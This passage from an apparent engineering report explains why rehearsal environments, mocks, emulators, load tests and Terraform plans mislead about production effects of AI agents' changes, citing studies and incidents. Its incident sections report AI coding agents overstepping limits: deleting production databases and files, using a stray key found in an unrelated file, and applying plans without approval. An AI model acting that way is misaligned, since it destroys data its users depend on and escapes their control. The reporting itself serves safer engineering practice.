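GoCardless and Railway recovered once the lock was gone, but some systems stay overloaded after the original problem has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls these metastable failures and notes that they are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an overload that continues after its initial cause is gone. A system can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background work temporarily reduces its capacity to 600, so requests start to fail, and clients' retries double the load to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep failing and clients keep retrying.

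In this simple model, where retries at most double the load, a system is vulnerable when it normally runs above half its capacity. Suppose the booking company's system receives 700 requests a second and can handle 1,500. It could handle the doubled load of 1,400, so it would recover. Then the agent's change makes each request take slightly more work, and capacity falls to 1,300. The system still has almost twice the capacity it normally needs, and response times may hardly change. But the next brief disturbance could start an overload that doesn't stop by itself. A rehearsal wouldn't reveal this problem, and several quiet weeks in production might not either.

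Huang and colleagues counted 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They also classified four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade as metastable. These figures date from before agents made many changes, and they count outages, so they don't give the chance that a particular change will cause one. They do suggest that metastable failures are common among the worst outages.

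In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a study led from AWS, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues consider it infeasible to find the vulnerability in advance through load testing unless engineers first narrow down the huge number of possible conditions to test.

### Imitating production load

Teams can send invented requests to a test system at production volume, or send it a share of real traffic. Invented requests are easier to keep private, but they omit cases their writers didn't think of. Goldfuss warns in Increment that a test with too few fake customers may write to the same row repeatedly and so barely test how the database handles many separate new rows. Goldfuss also advises teams to run staging on the same hardware as production.

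Other programs running on the same machine also matter, because they compete for its processor, memory and disks. Cloud companies can't normally share their customers' programs for testing, but they do record how much of each resource those programs use. *Mimesys* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns such records into programs that create similar competition.

Kim and colleagues used 14 small programs called stressors, each of which strains the machine in a particular way. Turning a stressor up or down doesn't work well because the effect can be disproportionate. In one case, running a memory stressor on eight threads instead of one increased memory traffic by a factor of 1,800. The researchers therefore ran thousands of combinations and used the results to train a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to choose a mix of stressors that would reproduce a given pattern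 of resource use. The model chooses a new mix for each second of the record, based partly on the previous second's mix. In a final stage of training, the researchers ran the chosen mixes on real machines and rewarded the model when resource use matched that of real applications.

The Mimesys evaluation ran six applications alongside either real workloads or imitations of them. On average, the slowdown from Mimesys's imitations differed from the real slowdown by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 19.4 for the next best method. An error of 8.3 points is still large for some decisions. In the two applications shown in detail, real workloads reduced throughput (the amount of work done per second) by between 3% and 25%.

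Matching processor use was not enough to reproduce the workloads' effect on a database. In one test, a data-processing job and a web server slowed the database by up to 37%, apparently because the job was competing with it for memory. Two simpler imitations closely matched the real processor use, but the database's throughput was off by an average of 9% with one and 30% with the other. With Mimesys, the average error was 4%.

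Mimesys was much less reliable at predicting response times for the slowest requests than at predicting throughput. For Redis, a data store that many websites use as a cache, its error in throughput was only 5.3 points, but the predicted increase in response time for the slowest 1% of requests could be wrong by a factor of nine. A team that looked only at average throughput could approve a change that makes some customers wait far longer than expected. Errors also depended on the hardware. When the researchers ran workloads made for one generation of Intel processor on a newer one, errors were 190% higher than for workloads made for the newer processor.

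Even a perfect imitation of resource use wouldn't reproduce the booking company's lock queue, because the stressors don't log in, sign up or hold locks on the customer table. A PostgreSQL process that can't get a lock goes to sleep, so a blocked database may use no more processor time than an idle one. To rehearse the migration under load, the company needs simulated customers who log in and sign up while the script runs, and at least one slow report already in progress.

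## Imitated outside services

The booking company also stores customer information with other companies. When somebody deletes a customer record, the application sends the payment provider a request to delete its record of that customer. The provider then removes the saved card and cancels any instalments still due. In the preview environment, a mock replaces the provider; it returns "deleted" for every such request and does nothing else.

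The agent's script moves the bookings from record 4571 to record 120 and deletes record 4571. If that customer is paying for a trip in four instalments, the provider holds the payment plan under record 4571. In the rehearsal, the deletion succeeds and the trip appears under record 120, as it should. In production, the deletion also leads the provider to cancel the plan, and the company stops collecting money for a trip it still has to provide. Even a full, fresh branch of the database can't reveal this, because the plan exists only in the provider's systems.

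### What a mock can show

A test with a mock can check that the application sent the right message, but not what the message would have done. Mazhar, Alam and colleagues distinguish emulators from mocks on this basis in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (2025), since a test on an emulator can also check what a call changed. With a good emulator of the payment provider, the agent could look up the payment plan after the deletion and confirm that it was gone.

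Coding agents add mocks more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits (saved sets of code changes) from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Agents mostly used plain mocks, while other developers also widely used "fakes", simplified working versions of a service that are closer to emulators. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate but less effective at checking real interactions. They identified mocks by the names in the code and did not measure how many faults the tests missed.

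A mock is much more useful if it logs the requests it receives. The email tool in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* wrote each message to a log, returned "success" and sent nothing. The log showed that in one run the agent had written to 220 people when only 14 were eligible. If the booking company has 3,000 duplicate records, a similar log would show 3,000 requests to delete customers at the payment provider. The agent's report doesn't mention these requests, but a reviewer who saw them in the log could find out how the provider handles them before approving the script.

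### Comparing emulators with the real services

Teams can usually get a ready-made emulator for common cloud services such as file storage and databases. Mazhar and colleagues tested two popular ones: Azurite, Microsoft's emulator of its Azure storage services, and LocalStack, an independent emulator of Amazon Web Services (AWS). They used differential testing, which sends the same calls to two systems and compares the results.

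A program generated sequences of calls, such as creating a storage container and then uploading a file to it, and varied the values in each call. The researchers compared the replies and error codes. They also compared the stored data, because two systems can give the same reply and still do different things. They ran the program for more than ten hours on each emulator and stopped when it found nothing new.

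The five services studied offer 255 operations, and the emulator behaved differently from the real service in 94 of them (37%). The rate ranged from 7% for Azure's table storage to 51% for Amazon's DynamoDB database. The emulators' developers had certified 37 of the 94 operations as fully supported. LocalStack's developers use five certification methods, and 22 of the operations that differed had passed all five.

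Mazhar and colleagues then ran the existing tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the real services. The differences they found there had a very different mix of effects:

| Effect of the difference | Generated calls | Projects' own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the emulator but not on the real service | 35 | 96 |
| Fails on the emulator but works on the real service (false alarm) | 45 | 4 |
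| Fails on both, with a misleading error from one | 18 | Not applicable |
| Total | 98 | 100 |

False alarms were the most common effect with generated calls but almost disappeared in the projects' own tests, probably because nine of the ten projects already used emulators in their automated testing. When a test failed on the emulator, the developers would have noticed and changed the code or the test until it passed, but nothing would have alerted them to a test that passed when it should have failed. An agent that keeps editing its script until it runs on the emulator without errors filters out false alarms in the same way, so most of the remaining differences will hide harm.

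One project, a Microsoft library for long-running jobs called DurableTask, accounts for 79 of the 96, and five of the ten projects had no differing results. Even without DurableTask, 17 of the remaining 21 differences were tests that passed on the emulator but failed on the real service. Some of these would not do damage in production because they would cause an obvious error as soon as the code ran.

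In the five affected projects, 339 tests used at least one operation that differs between the imitation and the real service, but only 100 of them gave a different result. The others probably never sent the values that expose the difference.

Some researchers nevertheless treat emulators as equivalent to the real services. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), a benchmark of cloud configurations written by language models, uses the emulator LocalStack as "a complete replacement for real AWS services". This makes the results easier to repeat, partly because it removes the restrictions of individual AWS accounts. But a company's production account has such restrictions, and a configuration that violates them will fail there.

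### Three calls that succeed on the emulator

Azure acknowledges a request to delete a storage container immediately, then deletes the container in the background, which takes longer if it holds more data. If a program tries to create a container with the same name before the deletion finishes, Azure returns an error. Azurite finishes the deletion before it replies, so this error never occurs there. One of DurableTask's tests deletes and recreates a container in this way, so it always passes on Azurite but fails on Azure.

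The booking company's agent could have the same problem if it reorganised the passport scans by deleting their container and creating a new one. In production the script would stop after deleting the old scans but before creating a container for the new ones.

Azure can also restore a deleted container. Azurite gives the same successful reply but creates a new, empty container, so an agent that reads only the reply can't tell whether its backup plan works. The difference can also hide harm when a script restores a container just to reuse its name. On Azurite the container will be empty, but on Azure it will hold all the old files, perhaps including passport scans that the company was obliged to delete. In seven of the 98 differences, the replies matched but the stored data differed.

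Permission checks are a third weak point. AWS and Azure require authorisation for sensitive operations, such as changing who can read stored files. The emulators often accepted these requests without it, and this accounted for 8% of the differences. A script whose account lacks permission would therefore work in the emulator and fail in production, possibly after making other changes.

### Where the differences come from

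Developers build much of an emulator from the cloud company's published specification, a machine-readable list of operations, values and errors. Mazhar and colleagues traced 32 of the 98 differences to gaps in these specifications. Azure's specification for file storage, for example, places no limits on 44 of its 107 parameters. Permission rules often appear in the written explanation but not in the machine-readable part.

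Another 21 differences concerned behaviour that specifications don't usually cover, such as whether a deletion finishes before the service replies, or what happens when a program deletes a setting that never existed. In some cases like this last one, LocalStack reported success where AWS returned an error.

The remaining 45 were defects, mostly features that the emulators' developers had not yet built. An emulator usually returns an error when a feature is missing, so these gaps are more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide harm. Missing rules are more dangerous, because an emulator that lacks a rule will usually accept a call that breaks it. The researchers also found two bugs in the real cloud services.

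The study covered only whether operations worked correctly, not how fast they ran, because a program on a laptop is not expected to match the speed of a cloud service. But speed can determine whether a change succeeds. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), which tested banking software on an imitation of AWS, warns that the emulator Moto does not reproduce AWS's response times or its throttling, which rejects calls that arrive too quickly. An agent could therefore send a million calls to Moto in quick succession without learning that AWS would have rejected most of them.

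### Choosing which tests to run on the real cloud

A team can use the emulator for most tests and the real service for the doubtful ones. Mazhar and colleagues built a tool called ET to make this choice. ET runs every test on the emulator first and records the calls it makes. It then decides whether to repeat the test on the real cloud, using one of three policies:

- **Known differences.** ET repeats the test if it uses an operation known to differ. This requires somebody to keep the list of such operations up to date.
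- **Known matches.** ET repeats the test unless its whole sequence of calls has already produced the same replies on both systems. The order matters because deleting a container and creating one may each work alone but fail together.
- **Combined.** ET repeats the test only if it uses an operation known to differ and its sequence has not already matched.

The combined policy did best, but the share of cloud calls it avoided varied widely among the five projects tested. It avoided all the calls for one project, 99% for another, and 47% and 30% for two more. It avoided none for DurableTask, because every test used an operation known to differ and the order of the calls kept changing. Because the projects varied greatly in size, the policy avoided only about 22% of calls overall.

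For a single risky change, an emulator may not save enough money to be worth using. Orleans, another of the projects, has tests that make about 120,000 calls to Azure, and running them 500 times cost $74.50, or about 15 cents a run. Emulators save much more when a team runs its tests all day or uses more expensive services, and they also respond faster. But an agent testing one change to a file store can usually afford to use real storage in a separate account.

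A staging environment can't safely call a live payment provider, because a real call may move a customer's money. Some providers offer a test mode, which the application reaches with a separate key. Because the provider runs the test mode, it should behave more like the real service than a mock that the company's own agent wrote.

### Emulators that language models write

AWS alone has more than 240 services, and emulator developers can't keep up with them. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) looked at four of these services and found that Moto, which LocalStack builds on, supported 236 of their 731 operations, or about 32%. Coverage was 68% for DynamoDB but only 11% for Network Firewall, where a program could create a firewall but not delete it.

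Moto also handled some supported operations wrongly. AWS does not let users delete a private network while an internet gateway is attached to it, but Moto did. An agent's clean-up script that leaves the gateway attached could therefore work in tests against Moto but fail in production.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose that a language model should write the emulator from the cloud company's documentation. When they asked a model to write the code directly, it made many mistakes. They got better results by requiring it to describe each cloud resource as a state machine, which consists of some recorded facts and the operations that can change them. For a public internet address, the facts are its region, its status and the network interface it is attached to. The operations work roughly like this:

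1. **Create.** Record the region and mark the address as assigned.
2. **Attach.** Check that the network interface is in the same region, then record the link on both sides.
3. **Delete.** Check that no network interface is attached, then mark the address as idle.

The model can build these operations from only four kinds of step: reading a fact, changing a fact, checking a condition, and triggering an operation on another resource. Automatic checks then look for descriptions that make no sense, such as an operation that should only display information but also changes it. An ordinary program runs the finished state machines, so no language model needs to answer the calls.

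Documentation can be wrong or out of date, so the researchers added an alignment loop that compares the emulator with the real cloud. For each condition in a state machine, the loop generates a short sequence of calls that breaks only that condition and runs it on both. If AWS accepts a call that the emulator rejects, or the reverse, a language model determines whether the extracted rules or the documentation are wrong and corrects the emulator. This is differential testing again, but it targets each rule instead of trying values more or less at random.

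The prototype covered all 45 Network Firewall operations, compared with Moto's five. Its replies matched those of AWS in 11 of 12 test call sequences, while an emulator that the same model had written directly as code matched in only three. For instance, the directly written emulator reported success when asked to start a machine that was already running, whereas AWS returns an error. Twelve sequences are too few to show how reliable the method is across thousands of operations. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that alignment improved the results significantly but give no separate figure for its effect.

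Alchemy, which makes software for managing cloud services, describes a larger effort in *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators*. Its agents take tests that pass on AWS and run them on a local emulator. When a test fails, the agents repair the emulator and aren't allowed to loosen the test. By the company's count, the emulator now handles 219 kinds of resource and passes 396 tests.

That is fewer than two tests for each kind of resource, and four services account for more than half of them. A test of a call that AWS accepts will show whether an emulator wrongly rejects it, but only a test of a call that AWS refuses will show that an emulator is too permissive. Catching Moto's mistake with the private network would have required a test that tries the forbidden deletion.

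### Imitations of office software

Many agents work with email, calendars and shared files, and developers have to build their own emulators of these services. *ClawsBench* recorded 169 requests and responses from real accounts with Gmail, Slack and three other services. It compared these with its emulators' responses field by field, and also checked what each request changed. It found 11 recurring classes of bug in the emulators, fixed them all before testing any agents, and listed 65 quirks of the real services.

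The most common bug was that an imitation returned a complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. If an agent's script moves a file and then reads the owner's name from the reply, it works on the imitation, but the real service's reply doesn't include the name, so the script may crash or leave the owner blank. Other imitations changed the wrong things after a request, or returned a fixed value where the real service calculates one.

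Even after this work, the imitations cover 189 of the services' 248 operations, and only 45 of Slack's 83. The 328 automated tests mainly compare the structure of responses, so a response with the right fields but the wrong numbers could pass.

The sandbox in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* had that problem. Besides the three search faults described earlier, it had a portfolio tool that returned the same plausible figures for every client, so an agent that looked up the wrong client couldn't notice its mistake. The repaired sandbox reports such failures openly, and a script makes 15 checks on it before each run.

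Error messages are particularly hard to imitate from documentation. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared imitations of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. Before each comparison, the researchers matched the imitation's state to the real account's, so that different data wouldn't look like different behaviour. Imitations built only from documentation returned generic errors instead of Lark's specific codes. Adding observations of the tools' behaviour made the responses about three times as similar to the real ones. An agent often uses an error code to decide whether to retry, change its request or give up, so a generic error may lead it to practise the wrong recovery.

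### Language models as stand-ins

Teams can also record real traffic and replay the closest matching response when a similar request arrives. This works only for situations that occurred during the recording. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from Sock Shop, a demo online store whose payment service declines any charge above $100. The recordings contained no declined payments, so when a test tried to charge $100.01, the replay tool approved it.

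MIRAGE has a language model answer each request as it arrives. The model's input may include the source code of the imitated service, the code of the program that calls it, and summaries of past traffic. The input also includes up to 20 earlier exchanges, so the model can keep track of, for example, the items in a shopping cart.

Zhang tested this on 110 scenarios, emphasizing errors and unusual cases, and ran each one on both the real service and the stand-in. The strict score counts a scenario only if the values the calling program reads also match, except those that naturally vary, such as timestamps.

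| Stand-in | Same structure | Same structure and values |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 11% | 0% |
| Rules derived from recordings | 13% | 1% |
| Recorded responses adapted to each request | 37% | 7% |
| Language model without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
| The same, with one example response for each type of request | 77% | 40% |
| Language model with the service's source code | 99% | 93% |

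Replay scored so low partly because the recordings for two of the three test systems contained no response bodies and the scenarios concentrated on cases that recordings tend to miss. Replay should do much better on ordinary requests that a team has recorded in full.

The booking company can't read its payment provider's source code, so the 93% figure doesn't apply to it. Without source code, the model matched the values in 0%, 38% and 50% of scenarios for the three payment services in the study. A real provider publishes documentation, which might help, but Zhang did not test that.

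A stronger model is unlikely to make up for the missing information. Two stronger models together fixed only 11 of the 90 scenarios that the original model had failed without source code. A single example response for each type of request corrected the structure in 56 of the other 79. The company would gain more from collecting real responses, including refusals, than from paying for a stronger model.

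A model imitating a service can also give a plausible reply while getting the resulting state wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the current state of a simulated system, a command and the code that carries it out, and had them predict both the reply and the new state. The models were nearly perfect at predicting the state when the command changed nothing, but did much worse when it changed several values. When three to six values changed, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right reply in 76.5% of cases but the right state in only 8.5%.

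These scores are much lower than MIRAGE's, partly because the benchmark is stricter. It requires the entire state to match exactly, including clock times that a model may have no way to determine, and the main test did not let the models reason at length before answering. MIRAGE checks only what is visible to the calling program. But errors in hidden state matter when later answers depend on that state. For example, deleting a customer with a saved card and a payment plan changes several things at once. A language model could correctly reply "deleted" and then, three calls later, describe the plan as still active.

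### When the sandbox blocks the connection

Some rehearsals block the network instead of imitating outside services. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often blocking the network and other conditions change a test's result. Sandman is Amazon's system for running the sandboxes in which it trains coding agents. The researchers ran the tests for 500 reference patches (known correct fixes for software bugs) under 16 combinations of conditions, such as network access, processor limits and time zone.

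Fifteen of the 500 patches passed under some conditions and failed under others. Blocked outbound traffic made 11 of them fail, and a limit on the processor made the other four fail. In a larger collection of 2,401 tasks, the conditions changed the result for 115, or 4.8%. Since the patches were correct, these failures were false alarms. The rate would probably be much higher for an application like the booking company's, which needs a payment provider, an email service and several airlines.

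Teams should also check that the network is blocked. In one of Amazon's checks, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access could reach the internet, because Sandman, the software that created them, had applied the label without the rule behind it. If the booking company's agent had rehearsed in such a sandbox with the provider's real address and password, it would have deleted real payment records. Sandman now applies the label only when it also installs the rule.

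Before using a task's tests, Amazon checks that they pass twice with the correct patch and fail twice with an empty one. It rejected two tasks in the main collection because the empty patch passed.

The booking company could check its payment mock in the same way, by sending it a request to delete a customer who doesn't exist. The real provider would return an error. The mock will return "deleted", as it did for the 3,000 duplicates, so those responses are not evidence that the provider would have accepted the requests.

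## Settings, credentials and dry runs

The payment mock returned "deleted" 3,000 times because a setting in the preview environment pointed the application to it. Settings are values outside the code that determine which database, payment provider or mail server a program uses, so the same build can behave differently in two environments. A rehearsal can therefore give a wrong prediction because production has different settings. It can also damage production directly if one of its settings or keys connects it to a production system.

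### How settings come to differ

Web applications usually read their settings from environment variables, named values that the hosting system supplies to a program. People often add a variable by hand during an incident and forget to copy it to other environments, where the program uses a default value instead.

Suppose the booking company's application keeps deleted customer records for 30 days unless a variable called RETENTION_DAYS sets a different number. The variable is missing from the preview but set to 0 in production. The agent deletes a record in the preview, restores it, and reports that it can undo the deletion, but it couldn't restore a record deleted in production.

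Feature flags are settings that turn part of a program on or off, often for only some customers. If three independent flags are on for 20%, 50% and 50% of customers, a preview with all three off matches the settings of 20% of customers (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). The other 80% have a combination of flags that the agent never tried.

A preview environment can run older or newer software than production. It may be newer if it was built this morning and nobody has updated the production server since spring. PostgreSQL added the MERGE command in version 15, so a script that uses it to combine customer records will fail on a production server still running version 14. The error is obvious, but the script can leave the work half done if it has already committed its earlier steps.

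Permissions cause the same problem. The agent usually owns the tables in its preview, and PostgreSQL lets an owner add a constraint. The production account may have permission to delete rows without owning the table, in which case the script would delete 3,000 duplicates and then fail to add the constraint that prevents new ones. PostgreSQL can also hide certain rows from an account through a policy that normally doesn't apply to the table's owner, so a script could find every duplicate in the preview but skip some in production without raising an error. Emulators that skip permission checks also hide these faults.

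### Test keys and live keys

Using a provider's separate test key keeps a rehearsal from charging customers' cards, but it leaves the live key untried in three respects:

- Scope. The company may have restricted its live key to taking payments, while its test key can do everything. The provider would then refuse the script's deletions in production. A live key can also have far more power than anybody remembers.
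- Limits. A provider might suspend an account that suddenly deletes 3,000 customers. A test account may have no such control.
- Expiry. If live keys last 90 days and nobody tracks the dates, a change that takes nine days to roll out has a 10% chance of running into an expiry.

The company's release system can use the live key for one harmless read just before the change. This confirms that the key still works and belongs to the right account, but not that it can delete anything. Some services can check whether a key has permission for an action without carrying it out. Amazon's server rental service, EC2, has a "DryRun" option that does this, although it doesn't check whether a server of the requested kind is available.

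### How Terraform computes a plan

A dry run of a whole set of infrastructure changes is more ambitious. The most widely used tool for this is Terraform, which creates and changes cloud resources such as servers, databases and networks to match a written configuration. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, put its market share at 62%. Its "plan" command forecasts changes in four steps:

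1. Terraform reads the configuration files, which describe the resources that should exist.
2. It reads its state file, a record of the resources it manages and their identifiers.
3. It asks the cloud provider for the current settings of each recorded resource. This is the refresh.
4. It compares the results with the configuration and lists what it would create, change or destroy.

The "apply" command carries out the plan. As *Terraform* (2022) explains, a plug-in for each cloud provider turns the planned actions into calls to that provider, and Terraform then updates its state file.

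The refresh covers only recorded resources because a cloud has no central list of everything a customer has. Yang and colleagues note that a tool can look up a machine only if it already has a record of it. Terraform can therefore detect a manual change to a resource in its record, but not a new resource that somebody created by hand.

Suppose an engineer at the booking company responds to an outage by giving the database more memory and starting a new server that collects bookings from a message queue. The engineer does both through the provider's website and doesn't update the configuration. A month later, an agent decides that the queue is unused and removes it from the configuration. The plan shows that the database will lose memory and the queue will be deleted. A careful reviewer may ask why the database's memory is being reduced. But the plan doesn't show the new server, which will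 stop receiving bookings when the queue is deleted.

Differences like these between the configuration and the real infrastructure are called drift. In interviews at a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues found that engineers cause drift by bypassing Terraform for sensible reasons: to fix an incident quickly, to try out performance settings, or to turn on extra logging while debugging.

### What the provider checks only on execution

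Even with a complete record, a plan can't show whether the provider will accept every change. For example, a configuration with valid syntax can name an outdated machine image, the template for a new server. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes this as a fault that appears only when somebody tries to create the server. Services missing from a region and undeclared dependencies can cause similar failures.

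Quotas and other people's changes are even harder to predict. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the provider's error message "late feedback", because the agent receives it only after trying the operation and must then guess the cause. By then Terraform may have made some of the other changes in the plan, and it doesn't reverse them automatically.

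In an example from Li and colleagues, one agent tries to destroy a virtual machine permanently, while another tries to destroy it and create a replacement. If the agent making the replacement acts first, the other agent's command fails because the machine is gone. That agent keeps retrying and eventually destroys the replacement. This could happen even if each agent had made an accurate plan beforehand. The researchers are building CloudWeaver, which would check operations against a shared record and reserve quota for them before sending them to the provider.

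A team can learn more by actually creating the resources in a separate environment. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) tests on the emulator LocalStack for speed, then in short-lived cloud accounts for confirmation. A temporary account would expose the outdated machine image. But it has its own quotas and contains no forgotten server, so it wouldn't reveal the booking company's problem with the queue.

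### Agents that repair drift

Terraform's forecasts would be more accurate if somebody kept its configuration and record up to date. Yang and colleagues built NSync, an agent system, to do this. Every change to a cloud, whether made through Terraform or a website, eventually becomes a call to the provider, which logs it. NSync uses a language model to work out from the logs what people meant to change, then edits the configuration to match. It can't try its edits on live infrastructure, so it relies on read-only tools such as syntax checks and previews.

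The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift they had introduced into five Terraform projects, the largest with more than a thousand resources. NSync repaired 80% of the cases on the first attempt and 97% within three attempts, compared with 49% and 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. Without its memory of earlier repairs, NSync repaired 76% on the first attempt.

The first-attempt figures are more relevant to a company, because three attempts help only if somebody can tell which one is right. The researchers could tell because they had created the drift themselves. A company has no known correct repair to compare against, and Terraform's preview can't fully check repairs that involve unrecorded resources. These results date from 2025, so newer models may do better. But at an 80% success rate, one repair in five would still leave the next plan with a faulty starting point.

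### Grigorev's missing state file

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, lost a production database in 2026 after an agent worked with the wrong state file. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev himself describes a longer series of mistakes in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev wanted to add a second website that shared some infrastructure with his first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised him to keep the projects separate, but he didn't take the advice. He had also forgotten that Terraform's state file, which records the resources it manages, was still on his old computer. Without that record on the new laptop, Terraform's plan listed about a hundred resources to create, when he expected five or six.

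The plan was correctly calculated from an empty record, and the number was a clear warning that something was missing. But Grigorev had set the agent to run without asking permission, and it began applying the plan while he was still thinking about the number. The discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) quotes his original post, where he says he let the agent run both commands instead of going through the plan himself.

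Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over a zip archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. The agent then suggested a quicker way to clean up: running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev agreed, still thinking that the file listed only the duplicates. By then it listed the production site, and development and production shared the same state file.

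A fresh preview of the destroy command would have listed the production database. The state file had changed since the earlier plan, so that plan no longer predicted what the command would destroy, even though the folder and configuration were the same.

Amazon's database service deleted the nightly backups along with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, and Amazon found a copy it had kept internally. Making the copy available took 24 hours, and Grigorev then restored the site.

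### PocketOS and the staging task

According to the AI Incident Database, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A single API call to Railway then deleted the production data in nine seconds.

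When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. The more useful facts, which don't depend on that explanation, are that the agent was working on a staging task and could reach a key that worked in production.

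Railway's account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the command but differs on other points:

| | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The key | Every key had full power, and nothing warned users of this | Narrower keys existed, but this one covered the whole account, and the set-up process didn't make the choice clear |
| The deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate through this route, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |
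| Backups | On the same volume, so they went too, leaving a copy three months old | Railway also kept copies elsewhere, but the deletion made backups appear unavailable |
| Recovery | No answer from Railway after more than 30 hours | Railway recovered all the data |

The two accounts of the recovery cover different times. Crane's customers spent the Saturday handing over cars without records of recent reservations, while PocketOS worked from its old backup. By 30 April, both Crane and Railway said the data had been restored, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

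The narrower keys Abdelwahab describes, which are limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, might not have prevented the deletion. A key limited to staging would have protected production, but Crane needed to manage live domains. A key limited to the production environment could apparently still have deleted the production volume, because these limits restrict where a key works, not which operations it allows. So Crane's request for keys limited by operation is still reasonable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through this route.

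Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Cursor's general security documentation says terminal commands need a person's approval by default, but users can turn this off. It also says the list of pre-approved commands is not a security control. Crane's post doesn't mention which approval setting was on, so it doesn't establish whether the default failed or somebody had changed it.

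### When the dry run deletes the database

In the July 2026 case, a command that should only have compared two database structures destroyed one of them. The tool was Prisma, which many web developers use to manage migrations. Older versions of Prisma replay a series of migrations in a temporary "shadow database" to work out what they produce. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that this also helps to detect drift and possible data loss. The shadow database is a small rehearsal environment, and Prisma clears it before use.

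Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself. Some hosting companies don't allow that, so the user must give Prisma the shadow database's address. Prisma's manual warns that using the main database's address instead might delete all the data.

A developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. Claude ran "prisma migrate diff" and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. These details come from the fullest report of the case, Antipov's (2026) Russian article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the case to 28 July and includes the opening of the developer's Reddit post, which says that Claude wiped the database within ten minutes.

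Prisma cleared all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables that weren't in the folder disappeared. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of its content from backups and other sources.

According to Antipov's headline, Claude confused production with a test environment. The command shows that Claude treated the live database as disposable, but not why. Claude may have misidentified the database, or identified it correctly but misunderstood what the option does. Checking the environment would have prevented only the first error.

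People have made the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's support forum, azarapersi describes wiping a live business's database with the same command. An automated reply said that Railway couldn't restore the data. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, another user, yousefnijim, reports the same error on a database with 37 tables.

An empty database on the developer's own computer would have worked just as well, provided it ran the same type and version of software, because the replay starts from nothing and doesn't need production data. Isolating the replay would have reduced fidelity very little here.

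In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), Prisma presents its new version, Prisma 8, as the solution. It plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database, without connecting to any database. That removes this danger, but a plan made offline can't test the migration against real rows.

### Test copies that lead to real files and customers

Rehearsals on a single computer can fail in similar ways. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. The copy apparently contained a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored elsewhere look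 like part of the current one. The details are uncertain because the developer later deleted the post, but the mechanism is plausible, since a copied folder is not isolated if it still has links to the original.

In another case, a developer was testing safeguards against deletion when Claude erased their real 700 GB home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision".

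Test systems sent messages to real people long before AI agents ran them. On 17 June 2021 the streaming service HBO Max sent part of its mailing list an email with the subject "Integration Test Email #1". The text said that only integration tests used this template. HBO Max apologised the same evening, and the mistake did little harm. But the test evidently had both real addresses and a working connection to a mail server. The booking company's preview would need both to tell 3,000 customers that their accounts no longer exist.

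### How an agent can establish where it is

Before a destructive command, an agent should find out which system the command will affect. The obvious clues are poor evidence.

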